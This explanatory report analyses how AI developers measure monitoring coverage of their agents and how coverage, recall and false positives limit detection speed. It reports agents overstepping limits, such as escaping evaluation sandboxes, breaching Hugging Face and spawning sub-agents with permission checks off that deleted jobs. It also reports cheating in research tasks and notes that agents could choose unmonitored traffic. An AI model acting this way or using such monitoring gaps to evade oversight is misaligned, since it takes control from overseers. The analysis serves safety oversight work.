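| Other internal API traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and completion | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | Prompt and completion | 0.02%, inconsistently |

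This table contains coverage figures of both 100% and 0.02%, so a company and its critics could each quote the one that suits them. Anthropic also states that about half of the tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) from agent scaffolds reach the fuller monitor at some point. That is higher than the 25% for tool calls, perhaps because a late call's prompt repeats much of the earlier conversation.

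Low monitoring rates matter more when misbehaviour is concentrated in the traffic they apply to. According to ai.rud.is, all the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment risk rating occurred in traffic of which the monitor read 0.2%.

Some coverage figures are based on the products of an agent's work instead of the work itself. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, an OpenAI speaker said that a code-review model checks 100% of the pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) in the company's internal repositories. An agent that deletes files or copies data to an outside server can do so without opening a pull request, so this 100% only partly overlaps with the 99.9% of coding sessions. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists monitoring of Claude Code use, pull requests and security events as separate measures.

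### Share of the places where a model runs

A model usually runs in many places. People use it in the developer's own app, and other companies reach it through the API or a cloud reseller. The developer's staff use it internally, and it also runs during training and evaluation. If the developer publishes the weights, customers also run the model on their own machines, where the developer sees nothing. The developer can store every conversation in its own app, but under zero data retention it does not keep a customer's inputs and outputs after the model responds. A developer could therefore read every conversation in its app and still cover only a tiny share of the model's use.

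Several of the monitoring gaps that developers disclosed in 2026 involved activity that the usual total leaves out. OpenAI acknowledged in an August technical report that its earlier monitoring had focused on internal coding and not on research workloads. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, were running in those research workloads. The March figure of 99.9% could be accurate and still exclude all of that activity.

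Anthropic made a similar admission about evaluations, especially those run by outside organizations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company says it monitored some high-risk evaluations, including in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Claude models gained access to real computer systems during evaluations by an outside party. In its account of the incidents, Anthropic explained that those runs lacked the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses against misuse.

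Contractors are also easy to overlook. Anthropic pays outside vendors whose workers chat with its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026 this traffic, about 400,000 exchanges a day, ran without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic had not considered the platforms used for this work as a risk surface in its February risk report. A later automated review of the stored transcripts flagged 62 that did not come from deliberate testing, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

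These cases bear on developers' argument that light sampling is enough because a model that misbehaved often would show up even in a small sample. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that Anthropic failed to notice its models' unintended internet access during evaluations until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. The argument holds for behaviour that is common in the traffic the monitor samples. For example, if one session in a hundred is bad, a random sample of a thousand will contain about ten bad sessions. The argument does not apply where the monitor takes no sample.

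### Share of the kinds of behaviour

Nobody has a complete list of the kinds of behaviour that matter, so an operator has to choose a list to calculate behaviour coverage, and the choice largely determines the result. OpenAI says its monitors look for deception, cheating, reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task), data exfiltration, circumvention of safeguards, sabotage and destructive behaviour. Coverage is complete when measured against that list. If the list also included flattery, the fault in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, coverage by these monitors alone would be incomplete.

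Behaviour coverage also depends on how finely the list divides behaviour. An operator with a monitor for each of ten kinds of behaviour has a coverage of 100%. Suppose it then divides one kind, sabotage, into ten methods and finds that its sabotage monitor recognizes only three. The list now has nineteen entries, of which twelve are covered, so coverage falls to 63% although the monitors have not changed.

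Language-model judges make coverage easy to inflate. An operator can instruct a judge to flag anything that conflicts with the user's intent, then count almost every kind of behaviour as covered. A stricter count would include only the kinds of behaviour for which the operator has planted examples and measured how many the monitor catches.

One tool often covers much of the traffic while another covers many kinds of behaviour. The classifiers on Anthropic's generally released models check inputs and outputs in real time, but only for particular prohibited uses, such as malware development. The monitors on its internal agents check for a wider range of behaviour but, in most of the categories in the table, cover only a sample.

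### Share of the record

A monitor that reads every session may still read only part of each one. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder, and the agent deletes the only backup and answers "Done." A monitor that reads only final answers has nothing to flag. One that also reads tool calls can see the deletion, but it needs the user's request to judge whether the deletion was allowed. The chain of thought might show whether the agent had identified the file as a backup.

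OpenAI's March monitor reads all of these. Anthropic's widest monitor reads every extended-thinking completion from common agent scaffolds, but only the completion, so it has to judge the agent's conduct without the prompt. Both companies rely heavily on written reasoning, which works only as long as models continue to reason openly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risks of AI models, has tested how much the reasoning helps (METR, 2026). It gave agents a second task to carry out alongside an ordinary one, asked another model to flag agents that were pursuing the second task, and measured how the results changed when that model could read the agents' reasoning.

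Sometimes there is no record to read. ai.rud.is recounts an incident from Anthropic's August risk report in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company did not log this employee's AI use. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The deletion led people to discover the unmonitored agents. Anthropic believes this agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this without a record.

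Similarly, the setting that switched off the biological classifiers for the contractors also switched off the log of what the classifiers would have flagged. With that log, Anthropic could have counted the flags at once. Instead, it had to run a new classifier over the transcripts it had kept.

### Effective coverage

For one kind of behaviour, *effective coverage* is the share of all its instances that a monitor flags. In the simplest case it is the product of traffic coverage and recall, the share of real instances that the monitor flags among those it examines. A monitor that reads 99.9% of traffic and has a recall of 60% flags

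$$0.999\times 0.60 = 0.5994$$

or about 60% of instances. Reading the last 0.1% of traffic would add 0.06 percentage points. Raising recall to 70% would add ten. Once a monitor reads nearly everything, recall is the weak term, and a headline about 99.9% of traffic gives no information about it.

The simple product assumes that the behaviour is as common in the unread traffic as in the rest. If it is not, the operator has to divide the traffic into slices, parts defined in advance such as one tool or one group of users, and add them up:

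$$C_b=\sum_s w_{b,s}\,c_s\,r_{b,s}$$

Here *w* is the share of all instances of behaviour *b* that occur in slice *s*, *c* is the traffic coverage of that slice, and *r* is the monitor's recall there. Suppose half of all instances occur in the unread 0.1% of traffic, because people run agents with unusual permissions there. Effective coverage then falls from 60% to 30%, while traffic coverage remains at 99.9%. An agent that could choose where to misbehave would have a reason to prefer that slice.

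Recall also has to account for losses at every step between the monitor and a decision. At Anthropic, a second stage filters out false positives and passes about 50 agent sessions a week to researchers for manual review. If a monitor flags 80% of real instances, the filter keeps 90% of those, and reviewers recognize 90% of what reaches them, the whole process catches about 65% of real instances.

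*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, criticizes Anthropic's published tests for not reporting how many constructed attacks survived the later filters and reached a person, although Anthropic did report how often its monitors flagged them. Human reviewers also make mistakes. When Anthropic used automated monitors to find flawed training environments, reviewers in some cases dismissed correct flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Those flags concerned training tasks rather than deployed agents, but reviewers of agent sessions make the same kind of judgement.

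### How to estimate recall when nobody knows the true number

To calculate recall exactly, an operator would need to know how many real instances there were, including those nobody found. OpenAI says it cannot yet confidently measure its false-negative rate (the share of real instances missed) on open-ended real traffic.

The obvious way to estimate how much a monitor misses is to have people read a random sample of the sessions it did not flag. For rare behaviour, this takes a lot of reading. Suppose the monitor has found 1,000 real instances in 20 million sessions, and reviewers then read 3,000 unflagged sessions and find nothing. They can be 95% confident that the behaviour occurs in less than about 0.1% of unflagged sessions. But 0.1% of 20 million is 20,000, so the monitor's recall could be as low as 5%. To show that recall is at least 50%, reviewers would have to read about 60,000 unflagged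 sessions without finding any instances.

**Planted cases** avoid this problem, as planted faults do in tests of latency. According to GovAI, both OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitors on constructed transcripts that contain the kind of harmful action a misaligned model might take. If a monitor flags 170 of 200 such transcripts, its recall on them is 85%, give or take about five percentage points. That margin accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that planted attacks are easier to spot than real ones, which they may well be. OpenAI's monitor scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but the company notes that the test is easier than real use in several respects.

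Recall measured on planted cases can also go out of date. METR found that detection accuracy depended on how strong the monitoring model was relative to the agent, so an operator that upgrades its agents but keeps the old monitor can't assume that the earlier recall figure still holds.

**A second monitor** allows the operator to estimate recall on real traffic. Biologists use the same method, *capture–recapture*, to count fish: they mark the fish from one catch and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose monitor A finds 60 real instances, monitor B finds 50, and 40 of these are the same. A found 40 of B's 50, so its recall is about 80%. The estimated total is

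$$\hat N=\frac{n_A\,n_B}{m}=\frac{60\times 50}{40}=75$$

where *m* is the number that both found. Together the monitors found 70 different instances, so they probably missed about five.

This calculation assumes that the monitors make their mistakes independently. Suppose there are 200 real instances, 100 obvious and 100 subtle, and each monitor catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each finds 100, and on average they have 82 in common. Capture–recapture then gives a recall of 82%, but the true recall is 50%. The estimate is too high because both monitors miss many of the same subtle cases, as two language models with similar training are likely to do.

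The worry is greater if the monitor and the agent are the same model. Critics of OpenAI's system asked whether a model that had begun to scheme would report itself. A researcher on the monitoring team agreed that this was a concern to watch and measure. He defended using the strongest models as monitors for now, and said the team reads every session several times with different monitors, including older models. A network alarm or a user's complaint may be a better second source for estimating recall than another language model, because it misses different things.

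**Staff reports** are a second source of this kind. OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. Suppose there were 20 such cases. A monitor with 86% recall would have about a 5% chance (0.86²⁰) of catching all 20, so catching them all would show with 95% confidence that recall is above 86%. Showing with the same confidence that recall is above 99% would require 299 reported cases and no misses.

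The result applies only to the kind of case that employees notice and report, such as an agent deleting something or arguing with its instructions, which a monitor would probably detect too. Critics called this a low bar and asked how OpenAI tests its monitor against attacks designed to evade detection. The researcher replied that a model would first have to devise such an attack, and he expected the monitor to catch it planning one because current models seem unable to control what appears in their chain of thought. He also said it was a high priority to attack the monitor deliberately and train models to hide their reasoning, to see what the monitor misses.

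His reply is somewhat convincing for deliberate evasion by today's models, but less so for misconduct that requires no plan, such as when an agent misreads its permissions and never reasons about them. Neither employees nor a monitor that looks for suspicious reasoning would be likely to catch that, so we would learn little about it from a result of 20 out of 20.

The number of cases a monitor finds also doesn't measure its recall. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts of AI agents doing research, and it found attempts to cheat in 39, or 2.4%. The company was "cautiously optimistic" that this was most of them, because the model's misbehaviour still tends to appear in its reasoning. If recall were 50%, the real number would be about 78, and the monitor's output would be the same.

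### What developers state about their coverage

The GovAI study from early 2026 found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything about their after-the-fact monitoring of internal agents. It recommended that companies report the share of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of constructed attacks that reach human review, the share that reviewers then escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. An outsider could calculate effective coverage from the first three, at least for attacks like the constructed ones.

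Anthropic has since published the most detailed figures for traffic. In its August report, it also admits that monitoring does not reach all agentic use and that there are simple ways to disable it, though the details appear only in an unredacted version. On 31 August Anthropic announced that it had extended its monitoring to "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage", which could mean anything from just over half to nearly all of them. For its internal evaluations, it added a classifier that blocks an attempt to escape the test environment before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

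An employee of METR, an outside organisation, also spent three weeks in February and March trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Google DeepMind updated its safety framework to include manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment. This widens the range of risks the company has committed to considering, but it does not establish what share of internal sessions anyone reads.

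For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information about how they use and monitor AI internally. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. The executive summary contains no coverage percentages. The companies could redact information, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between them, so the report does not show which company monitors the most.

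OpenAI now aims to cover a larger set of workloads than the one it counted in March. In its August report, it set the goal of monitoring the chain of thought in all workloads where a model has access to tools, and it says it has already extended this monitoring to reinforcement learning and evaluations for its frontier models. The goal would include the research workloads missing from the March figure but leave out conversations without tools, in which a model can still flatter users or give bad advice.

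The report also contains a new 30-minute figure, counted from a different starting point. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity "is surfaced", meaning after a monitor has found it, so the figure excludes the time before the monitor reads the activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and if the teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

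OpenAI claims that its current monitor, had it been running in July, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. If so, that would be a large improvement. But OpenAI revised the monitor after the incident, knowing what the agents had done, so success on this one case is weaker evidence of recall than success on attacks the monitor's designers had never seen.

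## How does coverage limit the speed of detection?

Suppose a service handles 100,000 interactions a day, and a fault raises the share of bad outputs from 1% to 2%. The operator accepts one false alarm per 1,000 days and runs CUSUM, a procedure that adds up evidence of a change until the total reaches a threshold. CUSUM needs a few thousand judged outputs to detect this fault, so detection latency depends on how quickly the monitor judges them.

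### Reading a random sample

If the service has V interactions a day and the monitor reads a share c of them, it judges Vc outputs a day. An operator that accepts one false alarm in A days therefore has a false-alarm interval of AVc judged outputs. Putting this interval into Lorden's bound gives, to first order,

$$\text{latency in days}\approx\frac{\ln(A\,V\,c)}{V\,c\,D}$$

where D is the average evidence per judged output after the change, 0.00391 in this example. The diffusion approximation, which is more accurate at these false-alarm intervals, gives shorter times but almost the same pattern.

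| Traffic read | Judged outputs needed, first-order formula | Latency, first-order formula | Latency, diffusion approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,530 | 3.5 days | 1.8 days |
| 10% | 4,120 | 9.9 hours | 5.7 hours |
| 100% | 4,710 | 1.1 hours | 43 minutes |

Raising coverage from 1% to 100% makes detection 75 times as fast by the first-order formula. Detection speeds up almost in proportion to coverage because the same amount of evidence arrives sooner. The speedup is less than 100 times because a monitor that judges more outputs a day also has more chances to give a false alarm. To keep false alarms 1,000 days apart, the operator has to raise the threshold by ln 100, or 4.6, which takes about 1,180 more judged outputs to reach. If the operator left the threshold alone, there would be a false alarm about every ten days.

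With 1% coverage, about 353,000 interactions take place before the alarm. About 7,060 of these produce bad outputs, half of them because of the fault. With full coverage, the alarm comes after about 94 bad outputs.

Some faults end before a small sample can reveal them. If this fault lasts one day, a monitor that reads 1% of traffic judges 1,000 outputs, which add 3.9 to the CUSUM total on average. The threshold is about 7.8, so the fault will usually end without an alarm. *Sampling Constrained Asynchronous Communication* (2015) proves more generally that the lowest sampling rate at which a detector can still catch a temporary change as fast as with full sampling is roughly inversely proportional to the length of the change. Below that rate, the detector will almost certainly take all its samples from normal behaviour and miss the change.

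### Reading more when something looks wrong

A random sample ignores what the monitor has just seen. Banerjee and Veeravalli (2012), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings*, describe a version of CUSUM that uses it. The monitor reads every output as long as the total is zero or higher. When the total falls below zero, the monitor stops reading and adds a small fixed amount μ for each output it skips, until the total is back at zero. While nothing has changed, the share of outputs it reads is approximately

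$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+D(f_0\|f_1)}$$

where D(f₀‖f₁) is the average loss per output before the change, 0.00312 in the example. To read 1% of traffic, the operator sets μ to about 0.00003. A single good output takes the total from zero to −0.0102, and the monitor then skips about 320 outputs. A bad output takes the total to 0.693, and the monitor reads everything that follows until at least 69 good outputs have cancelled it.

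At the old rate, these bursts of reading nearly always end without an alarm. After the rate doubles, about half of the bursts that begin with a bad output lead to an alarm. By a rough calculation, the alarm comes after about 35,000 interactions, or eight hours. A random 1% sample takes 3.5 days by the first-order formula and 1.8 days by the diffusion approximation.

Banerjee and Veeravalli prove that, as false alarms become rarer, the extra delay from their method of skipping observations, compared with reading all of them, stays below a constant. In their simulations, the change to detect was a rise of 0.75 standard deviations in the mean of a measurement. Reading half the observations before the change added little delay, and reading a quarter added about six observations. Skipping half at random was considerably slower.

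For an AI system, this method needs a judge that can keep up with all the traffic for short periods. The sample is also no longer random, because the judge reads most heavily just after a bad output. An operator would need a separate random sample to estimate how common other kinds of behaviour are.

### Mistakes by the monitor

The calculations so far assume that the monitor always recognizes a bad output and never flags a good one. If it has recall *r* and a false-positive rate *f*, and a share *p* of outputs are bad, the share it flags is

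$$q = r\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

With a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%, a doubling of bad outputs from 1% to 2% raises the flag rate from 2.78% to only 3.56%. Detecting the doubling then takes about 13,340 judged outputs instead of 3,530, which raises the latency at 1% coverage from 3.5 days to 13.3. The operator could get back to 3.5 days by reading about 4.2% of traffic.

| Recall | False-positive rate | Flag rate before and after | Judged outputs needed, first-order formula |
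|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.00%, 2.00% | 3,530 |
| 80% | 0% | 0.80%, 1.60% | 4,420 |
| 100% | 2% | 2.98%, 3.96% | 9,160 |
| 80% | 2% | 2.78%, 3.56% | 13,340 |
| 60% | 0.5% | 1.10%, 1.69% | 9,850 |

False positives cause most of the delay. Among 1,000 judged outputs, ten are normally bad, but a false-positive rate of 2% adds about twenty false flags, and random variation in those hides the change. The stricter judge in the last row misses twice as many bad outputs as the one above it but still detects the change sooner. An operator that wants to stop individual bad outputs would prefer the judge with 80% recall, because it has higher effective coverage. The best setting for a monitor therefore depends on whether it is meant to catch individual bad outputs or detect a change.

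The operator also has to design the CUSUM for the flag rate, not the true rate of bad outputs. With weights designed for a rise from 1% to 2%, the total climbs on average whenever the flag rate is above 1.44%. A normal flag rate of 2.78% would therefore make it climb from the start and give a false alarm after about 830 judged outputs, which is less than a day at 1% coverage. Smaller errors in the assumed rates also matter. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) tested a yes/no CUSUM with slightly wrong values for the rates before and after the change. The CUSUM did substantially worse than a method that does not assume the rates are known, for every pair of rates tested.

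The judge's recall and false-positive rate can change if it is a hosted model that its provider updates. Suppose its false-positive rate rises from 2% to 3% while the monitored system stays the same. The flag rate rises from 2.78% to 3.77%, which is more than the doubling of bad outputs would cause. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes a way to distinguish changes in the judge from changes in the system. The operator sets aside a group of human-labelled examples, and the current judge rescores them at regular intervals alongside live traffic. Because the examples and their labels never change, a growing gap between the judge's scores and the labels must come from the judge. One anytime-valid test tracks this gap while another tracks the system, and the method attributes the drift to one or the other based on the order and timing of their alarms.

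That second test also needs proper control of false alarms. *Who Drifted* tried what it describes as common practice, which is to run an ordinary significance test at the 5% level on a rolling window and repeat it at every new observation. This gave a false alarm on 75% of streams that never changed. In streams with a real change, 16 of the method's 60 apparent detections came before the change.

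Human labels can also correct a judge's errors, though people can label only a small part of the traffic. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human labels with many labels from a model. In one experiment, a small question-answering model began to receive prompts too complex for it to answer correctly. Combining the labels significantly reduced the average time to an alarm, and more accurate labelling models gave tighter bounds on the error rate.

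### Waiting for a rare new behaviour

If a kind of behaviour has never occurred before and is serious enough, a single confirmed case justifies an alarm. The operator then doesn't have to wait for a rate to rise, only for the monitor to read one instance and flag it. If instances occur independently, the expected wait in days is

$$\frac{1}{V\,p\,c\,r}$$

where *p* is now the rate of the new behaviour. At one in 10,000, the service produces ten instances a day. A monitor that reads 1% of traffic sees one every ten days on average, and with 80% recall it flags one every 12.5 days. The wait follows an exponential distribution, so half the time it is under 8.7 days, but there is a 5% chance that it exceeds 37 days.

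On average, 125 instances occur up to and including the first one flagged. This number is 1/(cr), the inverse of effective coverage, and does not depend on how rare the behaviour is or how busy the service is. If the behaviour's rate were one in a million, the wait would be 1,250 days, but the average would still be 125 instances. An operator that can tolerate only ten instances of some behaviour therefore needs an effective coverage of about 10%, even if it does not know how often the behaviour will occur.

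But a flag is useful only if somebody recognizes it as correct. With a false-positive rate of 2%, the monitor also produces about 20 false flags a day, or 250 over the 12.5 days. The new behaviour raises the daily count from 20 flags to about 20.08, which is too small a change to see on a chart. A person or a more accurate second monitor therefore has to check each flag. For a behaviour this rare, false flags would be about as common as real ones only if the false-positive rate were near one in 10,000.

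To calculate the wait in days, an operator needs an estimate of *p*, and ordinary tests before release give a poor one. If a model gives a harmful answer to some question once in 10,000 attempts, 500 attempts have a 95% chance of producing none. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) obtains estimates of about that size from 500 samples by *importance sampling*. It creates an unsafe version of the model by steering its internal activations, samples answers from that version, and gives each harmful answer a weight:

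$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\{y_i\text{ is harmful}\}\,\frac{P(y_i)}{Q(y_i)}$$

Here P(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer *y*, and Q(y) is the probability that the unsafe version gives it. If the unsafe version is a thousand times as likely as the original to give an answer, that answer is weighted by a thousandth. Sampling from the unsafe version makes harmful answers common enough to study, and the weighting avoids overstating their frequency in the original model.

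Each such estimate is for one question, and the operator still has to know which questions users will ask. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead considers a distribution of questions and measures the probability that each test question produces the target behaviour. It finds that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of questions, which allowed the researchers to forecast risks for up to a thousand times as many questions as they had tested. From a test of 1,000 questions, such a forecast would cover at most a million interactions, or ten days of traffic in the example. Like importance sampling, this method works only for behaviour that somebody has defined in advance.

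### A fault in one part of the traffic

A fault that affects only part of the traffic is much harder to detect in an overall average. Suppose the rate of bad outputs doubles in 0.8% of interactions, the share that Anthropic's routing fault affected at first, and stays at 1% everywhere else. The overall rate rises from 1% to 1.008%. Evidence grows with the square of a small change, so each judged output provides about 12,000 times less evidence than it would if the fault affected the whole service. By the first-order formula, detecting the fault from the overall average takes about 43 million judged outputs.

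That figure mainly shows that the formula has stopped working, because at 1% coverage the operator has allowed one false alarm per million judged outputs. According to the diffusion approximation, an alarm comes after about 620,000 judged outputs on average when the fault is present and after a million when it isn't, so an operator could learn almost nothing from such an alarm.

Suppose the operator has divided the traffic into 125 equal slices, and one contains exactly the affected interactions. Within that slice, the rate rises from 1% to 2%, as in the original example. At 1% coverage, the monitor judges eight of the slice's outputs a day. If a CUSUM on this slice is set to allow one false alarm per 1,000 days, or per 8,000 judged outputs from the slice, it needs about 2,300 judged outputs from the slice to detect the rise. In that time, the monitor judges about 287,000 outputs across the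 whole service.

But the operator doesn't know which slice will fail and has to watch all 125. If each slice gives a false alarm every 1,000 days, the whole service gets one about every eight days. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowance of one false alarm per 1,000 days equally among the slices, so each may give one only every 125,000 days. This raises every threshold by ln 125, or about 4.8, and increases the total from 287,000 to about 441,000 judged outputs.

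| What the operator watches | Traffic read | Latency, first-order formula | Latency, diffusion approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 1% | 43,000 days (not valid) | 620 days |
| The affected slice alone | 1% | 287 days | 77 days |
| All 125 slices, corrected | 1% | 441 days | 225 days |
| Overall average | 100% | 571 days | 82 days |
| All 125 slices, corrected | 100% | 5.9 days | 3.7 days |

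Slices and high coverage therefore work best together. An operator will wait months to detect a problem if they read all the traffic but watch only the average, or if they watch every slice but sample only 1% of the traffic.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, explain why a false-alarm interval is not enough when an operator also wants to know which slices have changed. If nothing has changed and the operator acts on the first alarm, every reported slice is a false discovery, however long the alarm took. They propose limiting the average share of reported slices that are false, in proportion to the expected monitoring time. For example, an operator might accept that 10% of reported slices are false on average if it acts after an expected 100 days or less. This limit of 0.001 per day also guarantees an average of at least 1,000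 days between false alarms when no slice has changed. One of their procedures requires less evidence from each slice when several show signs of change at once, which would help with a fault such as one affecting five server types.

An operator can also move its reading between slices. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026), a review of the field, describes a scanning rule that reads one stream until its CUSUM total reaches the threshold or returns to zero, and moves to the next stream if it returns to zero. In the example, the monitor would usually read one good output from a slice and move on, but would stay after a bad one. By a rough calculation, this would find the faulty slice in six to eight weeks with the same budget of 1,000 judged outputs a day. The rule also needs no Bonferroni correction, because only one total is running at any time.

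*Change detection with adaptive sampling for binary responses* (Yi and Yang, 2025) tests a related idea on two production lines with yes/no results. The method samples more from the line that looks worse but always keeps a minimum share for the other. It detected a change more often than equal sampling did once the total sample reached 20 units. The normal failure rates were 5% to 15%, so the advantage might take far longer to appear at 1%. The minimum share still seems worth keeping, since a monitor that concentrates on one suspicious slice could miss a fault that begins in another.

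### Why slices have to come first

An analyst who looks for a bad slice after the event will nearly always find one. Over 50 days at 1% coverage, the monitor judges 400 outputs from each slice, and on average four of them will be bad if nothing has changed. Even then, about one of the 125 slices will have ten or more bad outputs by chance, an apparent rate of at least 2.5%. The Bonferroni correction allows for this if the operator fixed the 125 slices beforehand. If the analyst could combine server types, languages, customers and tools in any way, the correction would have to include every combination that might have looked interesting, and nobody can count those afterwards.

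The operator can examine a slice of traffic only if the logs contain the information that defines it. For example, if the logs don't record which type of server answered each request, the operator can't separate the traffic by server type later.

The slices also have to match the fault. If the operator divides traffic by language and the fault affects one server type, every language may show the same rise from 1% to 1.008%, and slicing doesn't speed up detection. If a slice is twice as large as the affected traffic, its rate rises only from 1% to 1.5%, and the latency at 1% coverage is about 790 days, compared with 441 for an exact match. Smaller slices make a close match more likely, but each one has fewer judged outputs a day.

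Halme and Koivunen consider an operator who doesn't know which slices a fault will affect or how strongly. With 125 slices, there are 2¹²⁵ possible sets of affected slices, so no monitor can run a separate CUSUM for each set. A simpler method adds up the individual slices' totals. In their simulation of 100 streams, methods designed for changes in a few streams were fastest when only one had changed, while a method designed for widespread changes became more competitive as more streams changed. An operator that expects both faulty servers and faulty model updates would probably want one detector of each kind.

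### Biased samples, long sessions and shared causes

All these latencies assume that the monitor samples outputs at random. Suppose instead that the software drops the few outputs that are too long for the judge to read, and that these include half of all bad outputs. Among the remaining outputs, the rate of bad outputs rises from about 0.5% to 1%, and detecting this rise takes twice as many judged outputs, about 7,100.

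Some behaviour appears only late in a session, as when an agent forgets a restriction after fifty steps. Judging whole sessions, as Xie recommends, makes each judgement more informative but leaves fewer units to judge. If the behaviour takes six hours to appear, the latency will be at least six hours, however much is sampled. And if only one session in a hundred lasts that long, long sessions need to be analysed separately, or the rest of the traffic will dilute the change.

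The formulas also assume that failures occur independently, although one bad document or instruction can cause failures in many sessions at once. Suppose the behaviour that occurs ten times a day instead occurs in groups of ten, once a day on average, and the monitor's recall is 80%. At 1% coverage, the expected wait for the first flag hardly changes, from 12.5 days to about 13. At full coverage, it rises from three hours to a whole day, because there is nothing to find until the next group of failures. If the monitor also catches either all the failures in a group or none, it misses one group in five, and the wait at full coverage becomes 1.25 days.

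## How can drift be detected when the correct answers arrive late or never?

A bank that approves a loan today may have to wait 90 days to find out whether the borrower pays. If its scoring model gets worse today, the first new mistakes come to light on day 90, so any test that counts errors has a detection latency of at least 90 days, even with full coverage. At 1,000 decisions a day, the bank will have made 90,000 with the faulty model before it sees any evidence of the problem.

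In many predictive systems, the correct answers (labels) arrive late, a delay that *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) calls verification latency. A bank confirms fraud after a dispute ends, and a doctor confirms a diagnosis after laboratory results. If the delay is unrelated to the answer, the error rate among the cases labelled so far is merely out of date. But customers may report fraud within a week, while the bank counts a payment as legitimate only after a dispute period of perhaps three months. All of last week's labelled payments are then fraudulent, and an operator who used only those would greatly overestimate how much fraud the model misses.

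Some labels never arrive. A bank that rejects an applicant doesn't learn whether that person would have repaid, so if a fault makes the model reject good applicants, the repayment records won't show it. The bank could approve a small random share of the applicants the model would reject and see who repays. This fills the gap in coverage but leads to some bad loans, and the results still take 90 days.

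### Testing errors once the labels arrive

Even with labels, an operator has to decide how large a change matters. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that ignores any rise in the error rate below a tolerated amount ε. The operator calculates an upper limit U₀ on the error rate in the reference period and, after each new label, a lower limit L on the error rate since then. The alarm goes off when

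$$L_t > U_0+\varepsilon$$

Both limits allow for chance, and the lower one is anytime-valid, so the probability of ever giving a false alarm is at most a level δ that the operator chooses.

In their simulations, Podkopaev and Ramdas tolerated a rise of five percentage points and used 1,000 labelled examples from the reference period. With this sample size, U₀ was about 2.5 points above the measured error rate, so the error rate had to rise about 7.5 points above that measurement before an alarm was likely, however many labels arrived later. A larger reference sample would reduce this margin.

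A long record of low error can also delay the alarm. When the data keep changing, the test tracks the average error rate since monitoring began. Suppose the rate is 5% for 9,000 cases and then jumps to 15%. With a tolerance of five points, the average doesn't pass the 10% limit until another 9,000 cases have arrived. The e-detector avoids this delay by starting a new test at every observation. False alarms are then at least 1/δ observations apart on average.

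Podkopaev and Ramdas also tested a classifier on distorted images of handwritten digits. Of the distortions they tried, only moving the digit consistently raised the error rate by more than ten percentage points, although it was arguably the mildest to the human eye. How different an input looks is therefore a poor guide to whether the model can handle it. This is a problem for the simplest way to avoid waiting for labels, which is to monitor the inputs for changes.

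### Watching the inputs for change

An operator without labels can still check whether the inputs have changed. A *two-sample test* compares a reference window, such as 500 X-rays from January, with a current window, such as 500 from March. One common measure of the difference is the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\text{MMD}^2=E[k(x,x')]+E[k(y,y')]-2E[k(x,y)]$$

Here *k* scores how similar two images are, x and x′ come from the reference window, and y and y′ come from the current one. If nothing has changed, images resemble those in the other window as much as those in their own, and the result is close to zero. To check whether the result is unusually large, the operator shuffles all 1,000 images into two random halves many times and recalculates it for each shuffle. The test raises an alarm if fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a result at least as large as the original. An operator can run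 the same test on the model's predictions, which are much shorter lists of numbers than the images.

Neither version uses any information about whether the model is right. The overall error rate is

$$R=\sum_x P(x)\,e(x)$$

where e(x) is the chance that the model is wrong about input *x*. A test on inputs responds only to P(x). Suppose the share of loan applicants under 30 rises from 20% to 40%, and the model is wrong about 5% of applicants of every age. The error rate stays at 5%, but with large enough windows the test will raise an alarm. If instead the applicants stay the same and a recession doubles the error rate to 10%, the test will raise an alarm only as often as it would by chance. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), practitioners rely on such measures because labels are late or incomplete, even though the measures correlate only weakly with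 real losses in performance.

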